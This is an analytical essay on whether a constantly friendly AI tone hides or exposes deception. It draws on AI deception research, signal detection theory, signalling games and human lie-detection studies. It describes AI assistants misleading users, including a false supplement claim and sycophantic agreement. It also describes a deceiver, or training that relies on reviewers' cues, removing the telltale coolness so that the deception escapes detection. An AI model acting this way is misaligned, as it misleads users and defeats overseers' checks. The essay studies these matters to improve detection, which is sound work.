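# Does Uniform Niceness Make AI Deception Easier or Harder to Detect?

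## What counts as deception by an AI, and what is a uniformly nice manner?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are conversational programs that run on large language models, which learn to generate text from very large amounts of writing. Their developers usually train them to sound friendly, and they tend to stay friendly whether the topic is a tax form or a bereavement. Assistants also give users false or misleading answers, in some documented cases because the falsehood served a goal. Does a constantly pleasant manner make it harder or easier for people to notice that an assistant is misleading them?

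Suppose a user writes that they have been anxious for weeks and asks whether a herbal supplement would help. The assistant replies that this is a great question, that the supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety, and that the user should feel proud of looking after themselves. The trial results are actually mixed. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim about clinical evidence as an example and describes three possible causes. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible guess. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe, because its training rewarded agreement. Or the user's false belief may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged.

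The cheerful wording fits all three. On the concealment view, this is dangerous because people judge sincerity partly by emotional cues in a message or manner, and an assistant that is cheerful about everything gives them no such cues. The contrast view holds that the same constancy makes deception easier to detect. Someone who has read two hundred cheerful replies knows the assistant's baseline, its usual manner, well enough that a stiff or oddly effusive reply would stand out.

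### Deception, error, flattery and omission

For this question, deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief because the false belief serves some goal. Many researchers use the word more widely. Shi and colleagues apply it to any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever process produces it, so all three versions of the supplement reply qualify. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, also sets intentions aside but requires that the receiver's mistaken actions benefit the AI system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) stresses a causal difference that these wider definitions blur, between a model that repeats a misconception because its training data favour it and a model that favours a false statement because the statement will mislead.

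A more formal definition comes from Ward and colleagues, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts it to algorithms. A speaker S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

For an algorithm, "believing" φ means operating as though φ were true. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception about the supplement therefore fails condition 3. A model that agrees with the user despite contrary evidence may well meet it, and whether it deceives then depends on condition 1. A true statement or a strategic omission can meet all three conditions, so deception does not require a lie. The three conditions do require the deception to succeed, so a user who sees through the supplement claim has not been deceived under condition 2.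 Research on detection needs to count such failed attempts, so the definition above includes the words "or trying to cause".

Tone could probably reveal least about an honest error. If a model processes a false claim just as it processes a true one, there is no reason for its manner to change. An expression of doubt may help the user, but it indicates the model's confidence and can be honest. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, explicitly classifies honest uncertainty as not deceptive.

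Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A simple test for it is to ask for the capital of France and add that one thinks it is London. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used this test on a large scale. A friendly manner is a poor guide to sycophancy, which usually appears as warm agreement, because a friendly assistant also agrees warmly with users who are right. A user would learn more by asking the question again without the opinion than by judging the tone.

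Omission is hard to detect from tone because only what the answer says has a tone. A reader who does not know that an answer omits a drug interaction has no statement about it to judge by tone. Omission is also hard to establish after the fact. *AgentDecept* counts silence as concealment only if the model knew the withheld fact, the fact was material, and the response would leave the user with a false understanding.

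Misleading by framing is different because the tone itself may mislead. "Good news, several trials found an improvement!" can be true and still give a false impression of the evidence as a whole. Shi and colleagues call this pragmatic distortion. In their survey of 50 benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models), every benchmark tested fabrication and 18% tested omission. Only three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main focus. So researchers have tested least for the kind of deception that a cheerful manner could help most.

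Fabrication in pursuit of a goal is the most promising case for detecting a lie from tone. Shi and colleagues expect a strategically deceptive model to internally represent the recipient's beliefs and the value of misrepresenting the facts to that person, while an honest model doesn't need to represent that value. Whether this difference ever affects the wording is an empirical question. A user would have to compare replies, because the same sentence can come from any of the three processes and a single reply will rarely show which one produced it.

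### Level and variation

Uniform niceness is a friendly, positive manner that hardly varies with the content, the user or the situation. It combines a high average level of warmth with little variation around that average, and either can occur without the other. If warmth is scored from 0 to 10, one assistant might score 8 on every reply, while another scores 10 when the news is good and 6 when it is bad, which also averages 8 over an even mix. Only the second assistant's tone carries information about the content. The tone of an assistant that scored 3 on every reply would be as uninformative as that of the one that always scores 8. The concealment view is therefore a claim about steadiness, and also applies to a flat, cold manner.

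Most experiments, however, change a model's average warmth rather than how much its tone varies. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, rewrote each of the models' replies to be warmer while keeping its content, and trained five models on the result. To check that the training had worked, they measured how much more probable a text was after the words "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose in all five models. Accuracy fell, though *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame. Because the experiment compares warmer models with less warm ones, it doesn't show what a steadier or more changeable tone would do. The training may also have made the models' tone more uniform, since a training set in which every reply is warm, whatever its subject, could easily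 narrow the range of tones as well as raise the average warmth.

### Where an assistant's tone comes from

After its initial training, a language model can imitate almost any manner of writing. Developers narrow that range in a later stage. Ibrahim and colleagues list the common methods but note that companies disclose little about their exact practice. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example replies in the desired style. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate replies, and training shifts the model towards what they prefer. Constitutional AI uses a written set of principles to guide the training.

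Human preferences alone may push models towards a single manner. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports how people rated replies to posts from Reddit users seeking support. Replies by human writers averaged 3.71 for empathy, and replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. If raters reliably like one way of sounding kind, training that follows their ratings is likely to settle on it.

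Companies also write down the character they want their models to have. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In early 2025, OpenAI summarised the document's default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful, with guidance on adapting it. The version of October 29, 2026, presented in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance around five values instead. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version drops much of the detailed style guidance. One of the five values, care, now means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Read literally, this means that a model's manner should change with the circumstances, but it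 doesn't show how far the models' actual tone has changed as a result.

Finally, users can adjust the tone themselves. ChatGPT has had separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm since December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them with sample answers to a request for job interview tips. With warmth turned up, the answer begins "You've got this" and suggests practising a few strong stories out loud. With warmth turned down, it gives much the same advice but reads like a leaflet, recommending company research, practised responses and relevant examples. Users can also pick a preset personality, though OpenAI warns that saved memories and instructions given during a conversation may override it. Two people who use the same model can therefore have quite different baselines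 for its tone.

### How uniform is the tone in practice?

There is good evidence that AI agents are nice on average. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions and found their comments more positive and less toxic than those of the human participants. They found the same on Moltbook, a platform where a variety of AI agents write all the posts, which suggests that the positivity isn't limited to one model. The AI comments were also more alike in meaning. Pairs of comments scored 0.225 for similarity in human discussions and 0.541 in those by generic AI agents. Giving the agents personas based on real users lowered their score only to 0.458.

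Models also express sympathy in a fixed pattern. Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or offering advice, and looked at the order in which they appear. One template fitted 83–90% of model replies in the sample used to find it, and 60–83% in a second sample. A short opening pattern, in which paraphrase and validation lead into advice or information, matched about 90% of model replies in the first sample, compared with 61% of human replies. The template describes only structure, so a model could follow it and still sound grave in one reply and breezy in the next. Still, in *MATE* (2025), people who talked with GPT-4o reported getting the same validation whatever they disclosed. Any one reply looked fine, and the repetition became visible only over several turns.

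Other measurements count against strict uniformity. The most direct comes from *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), in which 334 people discussed topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression with a chatbot based on GPT-4. A separate copy of the model scored the emotional tone of each side from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was the more positive party in 90% of cases, but its tone followed the user's, with a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of 3.90. On that line, the chatbot scores about 5.1 when the user scores 2, and about 8.6 when the user scores 8. A six-point difference between users therefore produces a difference of about three and a half points in the chatbot's tone, which is much smaller but still substantial. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found something similar in companion chatbots,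 which leaned towards optimism and joy while tracking the emotional course of the user's messages.

Models also differ from one another. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) again found AI conversations more positive than human ones, but the difference was much smaller for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. On one of two datasets, o3 was indistinguishable from people. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three OpenAI chat models with GPT-4o and found two friendlier and one less friendly. A user's sense of how the assistant normally sounds may therefore be outdated after the next release.

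The premise that AI assistants are uniformly nice is therefore only partly true. Assistants are reliably more positive than people and express sympathy in a repetitive way, but their tone varies with the user's mood, the model and the settings. These studies mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025, and none measures how much tone varies in the leading models of late 2026. When an assistant grows more sombre because the user is sad, the change reflects the user's message and indicates very little about whether the answer is true.

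### What "harder to detect" means

Psychologists who study detection separate two things that everyday language runs together. Suppose a user reads a mixture of honest and deceptive answers and labels each one. Let H be the share of deceptive answers that the user calls deceptive, and F the share of honest answers that the user wrongly calls deceptive. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well the user tells deceptive answers from honest ones, whatever their general readiness to suspect:

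d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias, written c, is that general readiness:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the model behind the formulas, each answer leaves the user with an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from honest answers form one bell curve, and those from deceptive answers form another of equal width, usually somewhat higher on the scale. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The user calls an answer deceptive when the impression passes a threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that the user judges more answers honest than a neutral judge would, a tendency psychologists call truth bias.

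"Harder to detect" can mean a fall in d′ or a rise in c, as three invented users show:

| User | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Less able to tell | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |
| More trusting | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1.06 | 0.28 |

Both of the other users catch 60 of every 100 deceptive answers, down from 70 at the starting point. The first is half as able to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. The second can tell them apart as well as before but needs more evidence before objecting, and so makes fewer false accusations. A warning might help the second, more trusting user by lowering that threshold. It would do little for the first, who would catch more lies only by also rejecting more honest answers. The concealment view predicts a fall in d′, the ability to tell the difference, and the contrast view predicts a rise. Neither is directly about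 the threshold, c, although warmth could plausibly affect it by making people less suspicious. A study that reports only how many deceptive answers people caught cannot separate a change in d′ from a change in c.

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a source and how reliable it is. Someone who accepts 95% of the answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time relies on it too much. But a good match on average is not enough. A user who accepted 80% of that assistant's answers at random would match its reliability exactly, but would make the right decision only 68% of the time and have a d′ of zero, because their choices wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

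## When would a constant tone hide a lie, and when would it expose one?

Whether a steady tone lowers or raises a user's d′ depends on two frequencies: how often the tone changes when an answer is deceptive, and how often it changes when an answer is honest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines them:

odds of deception after the cue = odds of deception before the cue × likelihood ratio

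likelihood ratio = P(cue | deceptive) / P(cue | honest)

The likelihood ratio, P(cue | deceptive) / P(cue | honest), is how many times as often a cue appears in deceptive answers as in honest ones. If 5% of an assistant's answers are deceptive, the odds that an answer is deceptive are 1 to 19. Seeing a cue that is twice as common in deceptive answers raises those odds to 2 to 19, a probability of 9.5%.

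If an assistant is cheerful in every answer, the probability of a cheerful tone is 1 whether the answer is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the tone doesn't change the odds that the answer is a lie. A reader should be neither reassured by the cheerfulness nor made more suspicious by it.

### Four speakers and one cue

In the following invented example, a user reads 2,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and flags every answer that sounds cooler than usual.

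| Speaker | Cooler when deceptive | Cooler when honest | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Deceptive share of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 30% | 15% | 30 | 285 | 9.5% |
| Perfectly constant | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | No flags; belief stays at 5% |
| Nearly constant, cools mainly when deceiving | 10% | 1% | 10 | 19 | 34.5% |
| Nearly constant, cools for unrelated reasons | 2% | 2% | 2 | 38 | 5% |

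On the concealment view, a perfectly constant tone makes lies harder to detect because it removes a cue, the coolness that a variable speaker sometimes shows. That cue is weak, since nine out of ten flags are false alarms, but it is better than nothing. The argument assumes that the cue was informative. If the variable speaker had turned cool just as often in honest answers, 30% of the time, a constant tone would have removed no useful information.

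The third row shows the case that the contrast view describes. When this speaker turns cool, the probability of deception rises from 5% to 34.5%. However, 90 of the 100 deceptive answers come in the usual warm tone. That tone offers little reassurance, because the unflagged answers are still deceptive 4.6% of the time.

Information theory can compare a frequent but weak cue with a rare but strong one by measuring how much uncertainty each removes, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty removed by learning the result of a fair coin toss. On average, noticing whether an answer is cool removes about 0.005 bits of the user's uncertainty about whether the variable speaker is deceiving, and about 0.009 bits for the speaker who cools mainly when deceiving. So a nearly uniform manner can help detection in principle, but the gain is small, because a 5% chance of deception amounts to 0.286 bits of uncertainty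 and even the better cue removes only about 3% of it.

Which speaker a user should prefer also depends on the stakes. Suppose checking an answer takes one unit of effort and catching a deception is worth v units. Checking the nearly constant speaker's 29 flagged answers catches 10 deceptions, so it is worthwhile if v is above 2.9. Checking the variable speaker's 315 flagged answers catches 30, which is worthwhile only if v is above 10.5. But once v passes about 14, the variable speaker's flags become more valuable because they catch three times as many deceptions. Above about 24, the user does best to check every answer regardless of tone, which is probably the right policy for a question about heart medication.

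The nearly constant speaker's advantage also depends on coolness being fifteen times rarer than the variable speaker's in honest answers but only three times rarer in deceptive ones. If training made coolness fifteen times rarer in both, it would appear in 2% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio would still be 2, but the user would catch only two deceptions in 2,000 answers, and the cue would carry about 0.0003 bits. The contrast view therefore requires training to steady honest answers much more than deceptive ones, and training that rewards warmth in every reply gives no obvious reason to expect this.

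### Conspicuous breaks and informative ones

The last row of the table shows how the contrast view can go wrong. This speaker gives a cool answer only once in fifty answers. Information theorists measure how surprising an event is by log₂(1/p), where p is its probability. A cool answer from this speaker has 5.6 bits of surprise, compared with 6.1 bits for the speaker who cools mainly when deceiving and 2.7 bits for the variable speaker. Yet it leaves the probability of deception at 5%. A rare break in tone is evidence of deception only if deception makes it more likely.

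An assistant's tone can also change because of a new model, a different setting or, as in the experiment by Heffner and colleagues, the user's mood. A user who knows about such causes can allow for them, for example by asking whether a reply to a sad message is cooler than the assistant's usual replies to sad messages. This makes the baseline more precise, but few people will have enough experience of each situation to know how the assistant normally sounds in it.

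A tone that seems to signal deception can also turn out to be useless once the user accounts for the situation. Suppose that an assistant sounds grave on all 500 medical questions and cheerful on 1,500 others, and that 50 of the answers in each group are deceptive. Grave answers are then deceptive 10% of the time and cheerful ones 3.3% of the time, so a grave tone seems like a warning sign. But the user already knows which questions are medical, and all the medical answers sound grave, so tone doesn't help the user tell which of them are deceptive.

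### Praise that goes to everyone

In social psychology, Harold Kelley's 1967 covariation principle similarly holds that people explain behaviour by attributing it to whichever possible cause varies with it. If a teacher praises one essay in twenty, the praise varies with the essays and probably reflects something about that essay, whereas praise for all twenty reflects something about the teacher. This is the same logic as the likelihood ratio, with good and bad essays in place of honest and deceptive answers.

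Kelley distinguished three kinds of information that people can use to explain someone's reaction. Distinctiveness is whether the person reacts this way only to this thing, consensus is whether other people react to it the same way, and consistency is whether the person reacts to it this way every time. In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested the model on Yale students. They read short statements such as "John laughs at the comedian" and chose the most probable cause. A control group read nothing more, while the others also read, for example, that John laughs at almost every other comedian and that hardly anyone else laughs at this one.

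Without further information, the students attributed 24% of the reactions to the person. This rose to 86% when they learned that the person reacted the same way to nearly everything, that few others shared the reaction and that the person regularly reacted this way. When the reaction was regular, shared by others and reserved for this one object, they attributed 61% to the object, compared with 18% in the control group. Distinctiveness had the largest effect on both kinds of attribution. The students could therefore discount a reaction that someone has to everything. Young children can do something similar, as Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) report in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*.

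Users of an AI assistant have difficulty getting this information. McArthur supplied it in writing and noted that the method could not show whether people would look for it on their own. A student whose essay an assistant calls brilliant sees only that verdict, not its verdicts on thousands of other essays. The student could test the assistant by submitting an essay they know is weak. If the assistant calls that one brilliant too, its praise did not depend on the essay's quality.

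The same experiment suggests how people might explain a sudden change of tone. When the students learned that a person had almost never reacted to the object this way before, they became much more likely to attribute the reaction to the circumstances. A user who notices an unusually stiff reply may likewise look for a cause in the circumstances. That cause could be deception, but it could also be a difficult topic or a recent software update.

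### Why a friendly manner cannot vouch for honesty

Economists have studied when an observable trait can reveal something hidden. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer, and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't raise productivity in this model. To get an amount y of education, a less productive worker spends y in money and effort, while a more productive worker spends only y/2.

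Now suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 without it. A productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the productive workers get educated, so the employer's belief that education indicates productivity is correct. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing their own behaviour, and it is separating because different types of people send different signals.

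Education separates types of workers only if it costs them different amounts. Spence argues that if it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wages in the same way, and employers could not use education to tell workers apart. The result is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal.

Pooling can happen at a high level of the signal as well as at zero. Suppose that half the workers are productive and that the employer pays the average value, 1.5, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education, and 1 to anyone with less. Both types gain by getting the education, since the less productive end up with 1.1 and the productive with 1.3, compared with 1 if they go without. Everybody therefore gets it, so it doesn't show who is more productive, but anyone who went without would be worse off.

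An AI assistant's friendliness may well be very weak evidence of its honesty. If users abandon curt assistants, every developer has a reason to make its assistant friendly, whether or not the assistant is honest. Friendliness would separate honest assistants from deceptive ones only if it were harder for the deceptive ones, and a language model can write "I'm so glad you asked" before a false statement as easily as before a true one. People may differ from models if staying warm while lying takes them extra effort or makes them uncomfortable.

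Even when lying carries no penalty, a claim can be informative if the speaker and listener want similar things. Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate this in *Cheap Talk* with a company that can offer an applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. In their first version, Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding job if it is low, so she has no reason to lie and the company can simply ask her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so her claim gives the company no information.

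Most real cases lie somewhere in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models these cases with an informed sender who advises a receiver, who then acts. In this model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and communication can be more informative the more similar the two sides' preferences are.

The following example uses a formula from *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a shopping assistant does best when the user believes the quality is b higher than it is. For both the assistant and the user, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the user's estimate and their own ideal estimate. If b is 0.1, the assistant can sustain two grades of praise, lukewarm for products below 0.3 and enthusiastic for the rest. A user who understands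 this will estimate the quality at 0.15 after lukewarm praise and 0.65 after enthusiastic praise. For a product of quality 0.3, the assistant's ideal estimate is 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

In general, the border between the two grades lies at 0.5 − 2b. As b grows, the assistant gives enthusiastic praise to more products, and once b reaches 0.25 the lukewarm grade disappears. Every product then gets the same praise, so the user learns nothing from it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, which Wolitzky describes as the counterpart of pooling.

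A strong conflict of interest can thus produce a perfectly uniform tone, but so can training for friendliness in an assistant with no motive to mislead anyone. The user cannot tell from a uniform tone whether an assistant has a conflict of interest.

A model can write "this supplement has strong clinical evidence" as easily as it can write a friendly greeting, but the user can check only the claim, by looking up the trials. Farrell and Rabin write that people usually respond to cheap talk by starting from its literal meaning and then asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. That question is also useful with an assistant, and the answer doesn't depend on the assistant's tone.

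### A cue that lost its value

Language models have already made one written signal much easier to produce. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal, and tailoring the proposal to the job used to take time. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models were widely used, more tailored proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the worker's chance of being hired by about as much as lowering the price by $26 did, in a sample where prices ran from $30 to $250.

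After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the people hired would complete the job, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without signalling, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that writes a tailored cover letter at one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not see who had used it. People who still wrote their own letters therefore lost much of the credit for doing so. If readers could no longer tell a person's warm reply from a generated one, human warmth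 might become a less useful cue in the same way.

Both studies concern workers' ability, and neither measured honesty or warmth, but they show that people can learn to discount a cue once it becomes easy to produce. The change on Freelancer.com appeared within a month and was larger among experienced employers, who may have known the pool of applicants better. But employers find out whether the job gets done, while someone misled by an assistant about a supplement may never discover the error, and so has much less chance to learn to discount a confident, friendly tone.

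### When the deceiver knows what people watch for

So far, the nearly constant speaker has turned cool in 10% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. A deceiver who knows that people watch for coolness has a reason to change these rates. The deceiver could stay warm more carefully when lying. If deceptive answers are cool only 1% of the time, the user flags one deceptive answer and 19 honest ones, so 5% of the flagged answers are deceptive, the same share as among all answers. The deceiver could also be cool more often when telling the truth. If both kinds of answer are cool 10% of the time, the user flags 10 deceptive answers and 190 honest ones, and the deceptive share is again 5%.

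The deceiver can also avoid cool answers too thoroughly. If deceptive answers are never cool while 1% of honest ones are, a cool answer proves honesty. To remove the cue completely, the deceiver has to be cool as often as honest answers are. A deceiver that can do this without any disadvantage will leave the user with a likelihood ratio of 1.

This can happen without the AI planning it. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever reviewers spot a deceptive answer, and the reviewers rely on tone. They will catch deceptive answers that sound cool and miss those that sound warm, so training could remove the coolness and leave the deception. The same risk arises for any cue that developers use both to detect deception and to train it away.

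A cue remains informative if the deceiver doesn't know about it, can't control it or would lose too much by changing it. A researcher may be able to keep a test secret, but advice to the general public is unlikely to stay secret. Spence calls traits a person can't change "indices" and those a person can change "signals". A change of tone that inevitably accompanied deception would be an index. Language models can imitate so many styles that their tone probably isn't an index, but only experiments can settle whether it changes when they deceive.

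*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An assistant that cites a trial by name is closer to verifiable disclosure, because a false citation is easy to expose, but the assistant can still leave out trials that found nothing. When cover letters lost their value, the employers in the study by Cui and colleagues similarly gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs and are harder to fake. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is a record of how accurate its earlier answers proved when someone checked them.

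## How well do emotional cues and changes of manner reveal lies between people?

A constant tone can hide a lie only if a varying tone would have helped to reveal it. For decades, psychologists have tested whether a varying tone helps people detect each other's lies. In the usual experiment, some volunteers tell the truth and others lie, for instance about their opinion of a friend or a mock theft. Other volunteers then watch, hear or read the statements and decide who lied.

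### How often people catch a lie

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of experiments in which people judged whether speakers were lying. The 24,483 judges had no special training or equipment and did not know the speakers. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 messages of just under a minute each, usually half of them lies. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of the true messages and 47% of the lies.

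This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24 and, going by the two percentages, a c of about 0.17. The judges could barely tell lies from truths, and they leaned slightly towards belief. If 5% of messages are lies, as in the earlier examples, a message that an average judge calls a lie has only about a 6% chance of being one. The data included 2,842 people whose jobs should make them good at spotting lies, but they did no better than everyone else.

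These figures put a rough limit on how much harm the concealment view can attribute to lost cues. If every speaker had kept a constant manner, and the judges had lost every useful cue as a result, their accuracy would have fallen from 54% to 50%. The drop may be larger outside the laboratory, where liars often have more to lose and listeners may know the speaker well. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the speaker and listener already knew each other.

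### Weak cues or bad judges?

People might be bad at spotting lies because they watch for the wrong cues, or because liars behave much like truth-tellers. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) collected 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues relate to lying. Liars were on average less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less convincing stories, made a more negative impression and were more tense. But many behaviours had little or no link to lying.

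*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares those results with evidence on what makes listeners think someone is lying. The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A negative figure in the middle column means that listeners suspect people less when they show more of the trait, while one in the last column means that people show less of the trait when they lie.

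| Trait or behaviour | Correlation with listeners' suspicion | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | −.35 | −.18 |
| Pleasant face | −.44 | −.05 |
| Ingratiating | −.26 | .00 |
| Smiling | −.02 | .00 |
| Nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Uncertain voice | .43 | .14 |
| Plausible story | −.47 | −.11 |
| Details in the story | −.37 | −.20 |

People do use emotional impressions to judge sincerity, as the concealment view holds. A pleasant face or ingratiating behaviour makes listeners much less suspicious. But a pleasant face is almost unrelated to whether the person is lying, and ingratiation had no link with lying, although the ingratiation result comes from only 64 speakers.

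Nervousness is a more informative cue, but still a weak one. A correlation of .12 means that liars are, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation more nervous than truth-tellers. If nervousness follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, and a listener divides speakers at the midpoint between the two averages, about 55% of liars and 45% of truth-tellers fall on the nervous side. Being on that side therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises a 5% probability of lying to 6%.

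The same calculation for a lack of friendliness gives a ratio of 1.3 and a probability of 6.6%. This cue probably matters most here, because a constantly friendly speaker would remove it. Losing it would make lies slightly harder to detect. The estimate rests on six studies with 216 speakers and may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to show that small samples and selective publication could have greatly inflated many published cue sizes.

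To compare the two explanations for poor accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgements based on uncertain cues. It treats accuracy, here the correlation between judged and actual lying, as the product of three numbers:

accuracy = how well cues predict lying × how well cues predict judgements × how closely the two predictions match

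0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The last number is close to 1, so people give roughly the right relative weight to the cues. Perfect weighting would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other subjects, cues predict what people are judging with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, accuracy would more than double, to 0.47. People therefore detect lies poorly mainly because the cues are weak.

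Hartwig and Bond inferred the match from the other figures by division rather than measuring it directly, assuming that errors in predicting lies are unrelated to errors in predicting judgements. If those errors are related as closely as in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also objects to treating cues as independent when they occur together in conversation. Both points make it more plausible that judges are at fault, but neither means that the cues are stronger.

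People also know little about how they judge. A survey in 58 countries found that in 51 of them, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact. Yet in Hartwig and Bond's analysis, gaze aversion correlated only .28 with listeners' suspicion, and 30 other cues correlated more strongly. Looking incompetent had the strongest correlation with suspicion, at .59, but correlated just .02 with actual lying. People who say they would notice an insincere tone may therefore be wrong, and a survey of AI users' opinions alone would have the same weakness.

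### What a smile can hide

The idea that emotions give liars away owes much to the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. In 1969 they argued that a person telling a serious lie has to hide both the feelings the lie conceals and any guilt, fear or shame about lying. Some of this emotion, they said, "leaks" through behaviour the person controls poorly. They thought people control the face best and the legs and feet worst, so they expected the face to reveal the least. Ekman also drew attention to microexpressions, brief facial expressions that a person suppresses or covers within a fraction of a second.

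People often smile to hide other feelings, and one experiment shows why looking for smiles alone doesn't expose the lie. In *Smiles When Lying*, Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan (1988) studied student nurses who described their feelings while watching films. The nurses told the truth during a pleasant film and pretended to be enjoying something pleasant during a gruesome one. They smiled about equally often in both conditions, but honest smiles more often involved the muscles around the eyes, while smiles that masked distress more often contained traces of disgust, fear, contempt or sadness. The lie was therefore detectable despite the constant smiling, at least to researchers coding facial muscles from a recording.

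Later tests give less support to microexpressions as a practical clue. In *Reading Between the Lies*, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke (2008) asked people to respond to emotional pictures with either a genuine or a false expression, and examined 697 expressions frame by frame. Everyone showed an expression that did not fit the intended emotion at least once, so emotion did leak, but these lapses usually lasted longer than a microexpression. Microexpressions appeared in only 2% of the expressions, and never across the whole face at once. Untrained observers did only slightly better than chance. A 2019 experiment by Sarah Jordan and colleagues found that people who took a commercial course in reading microexpressions were no better at detecting lies than people who took a bogus course or no course.

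Bond and DePaulo also compared how well judges detected lies from the face and from the body. They measured accuracy as the difference, in standard deviations, between how honest speakers seemed when telling the truth and when lying. Judges who saw only the face scored 0.01, effectively zero. Those who saw only the body scored −0.15, and those who saw both scored 0.12. The face revealed as little as Ekman and Friesen expected, but judges did no better when they saw only the body.

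Defenders of leakage theory can reply that most laboratory lies are too trivial to produce strong feelings. Some evidence supports this. DePaulo and colleagues found clearer cues to lying when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake. Liars' voices were 0.59 standard deviations higher in pitch than truth-tellers' in studies with motivated speakers, and no higher in the others. In experiments that varied motivation, judges were also somewhat better at telling truths from lies when speakers had a motive to be believed, by 0.17 standard deviations. But across all the studies Bond and DePaulo compared, motivation did not make lies easier to detect.

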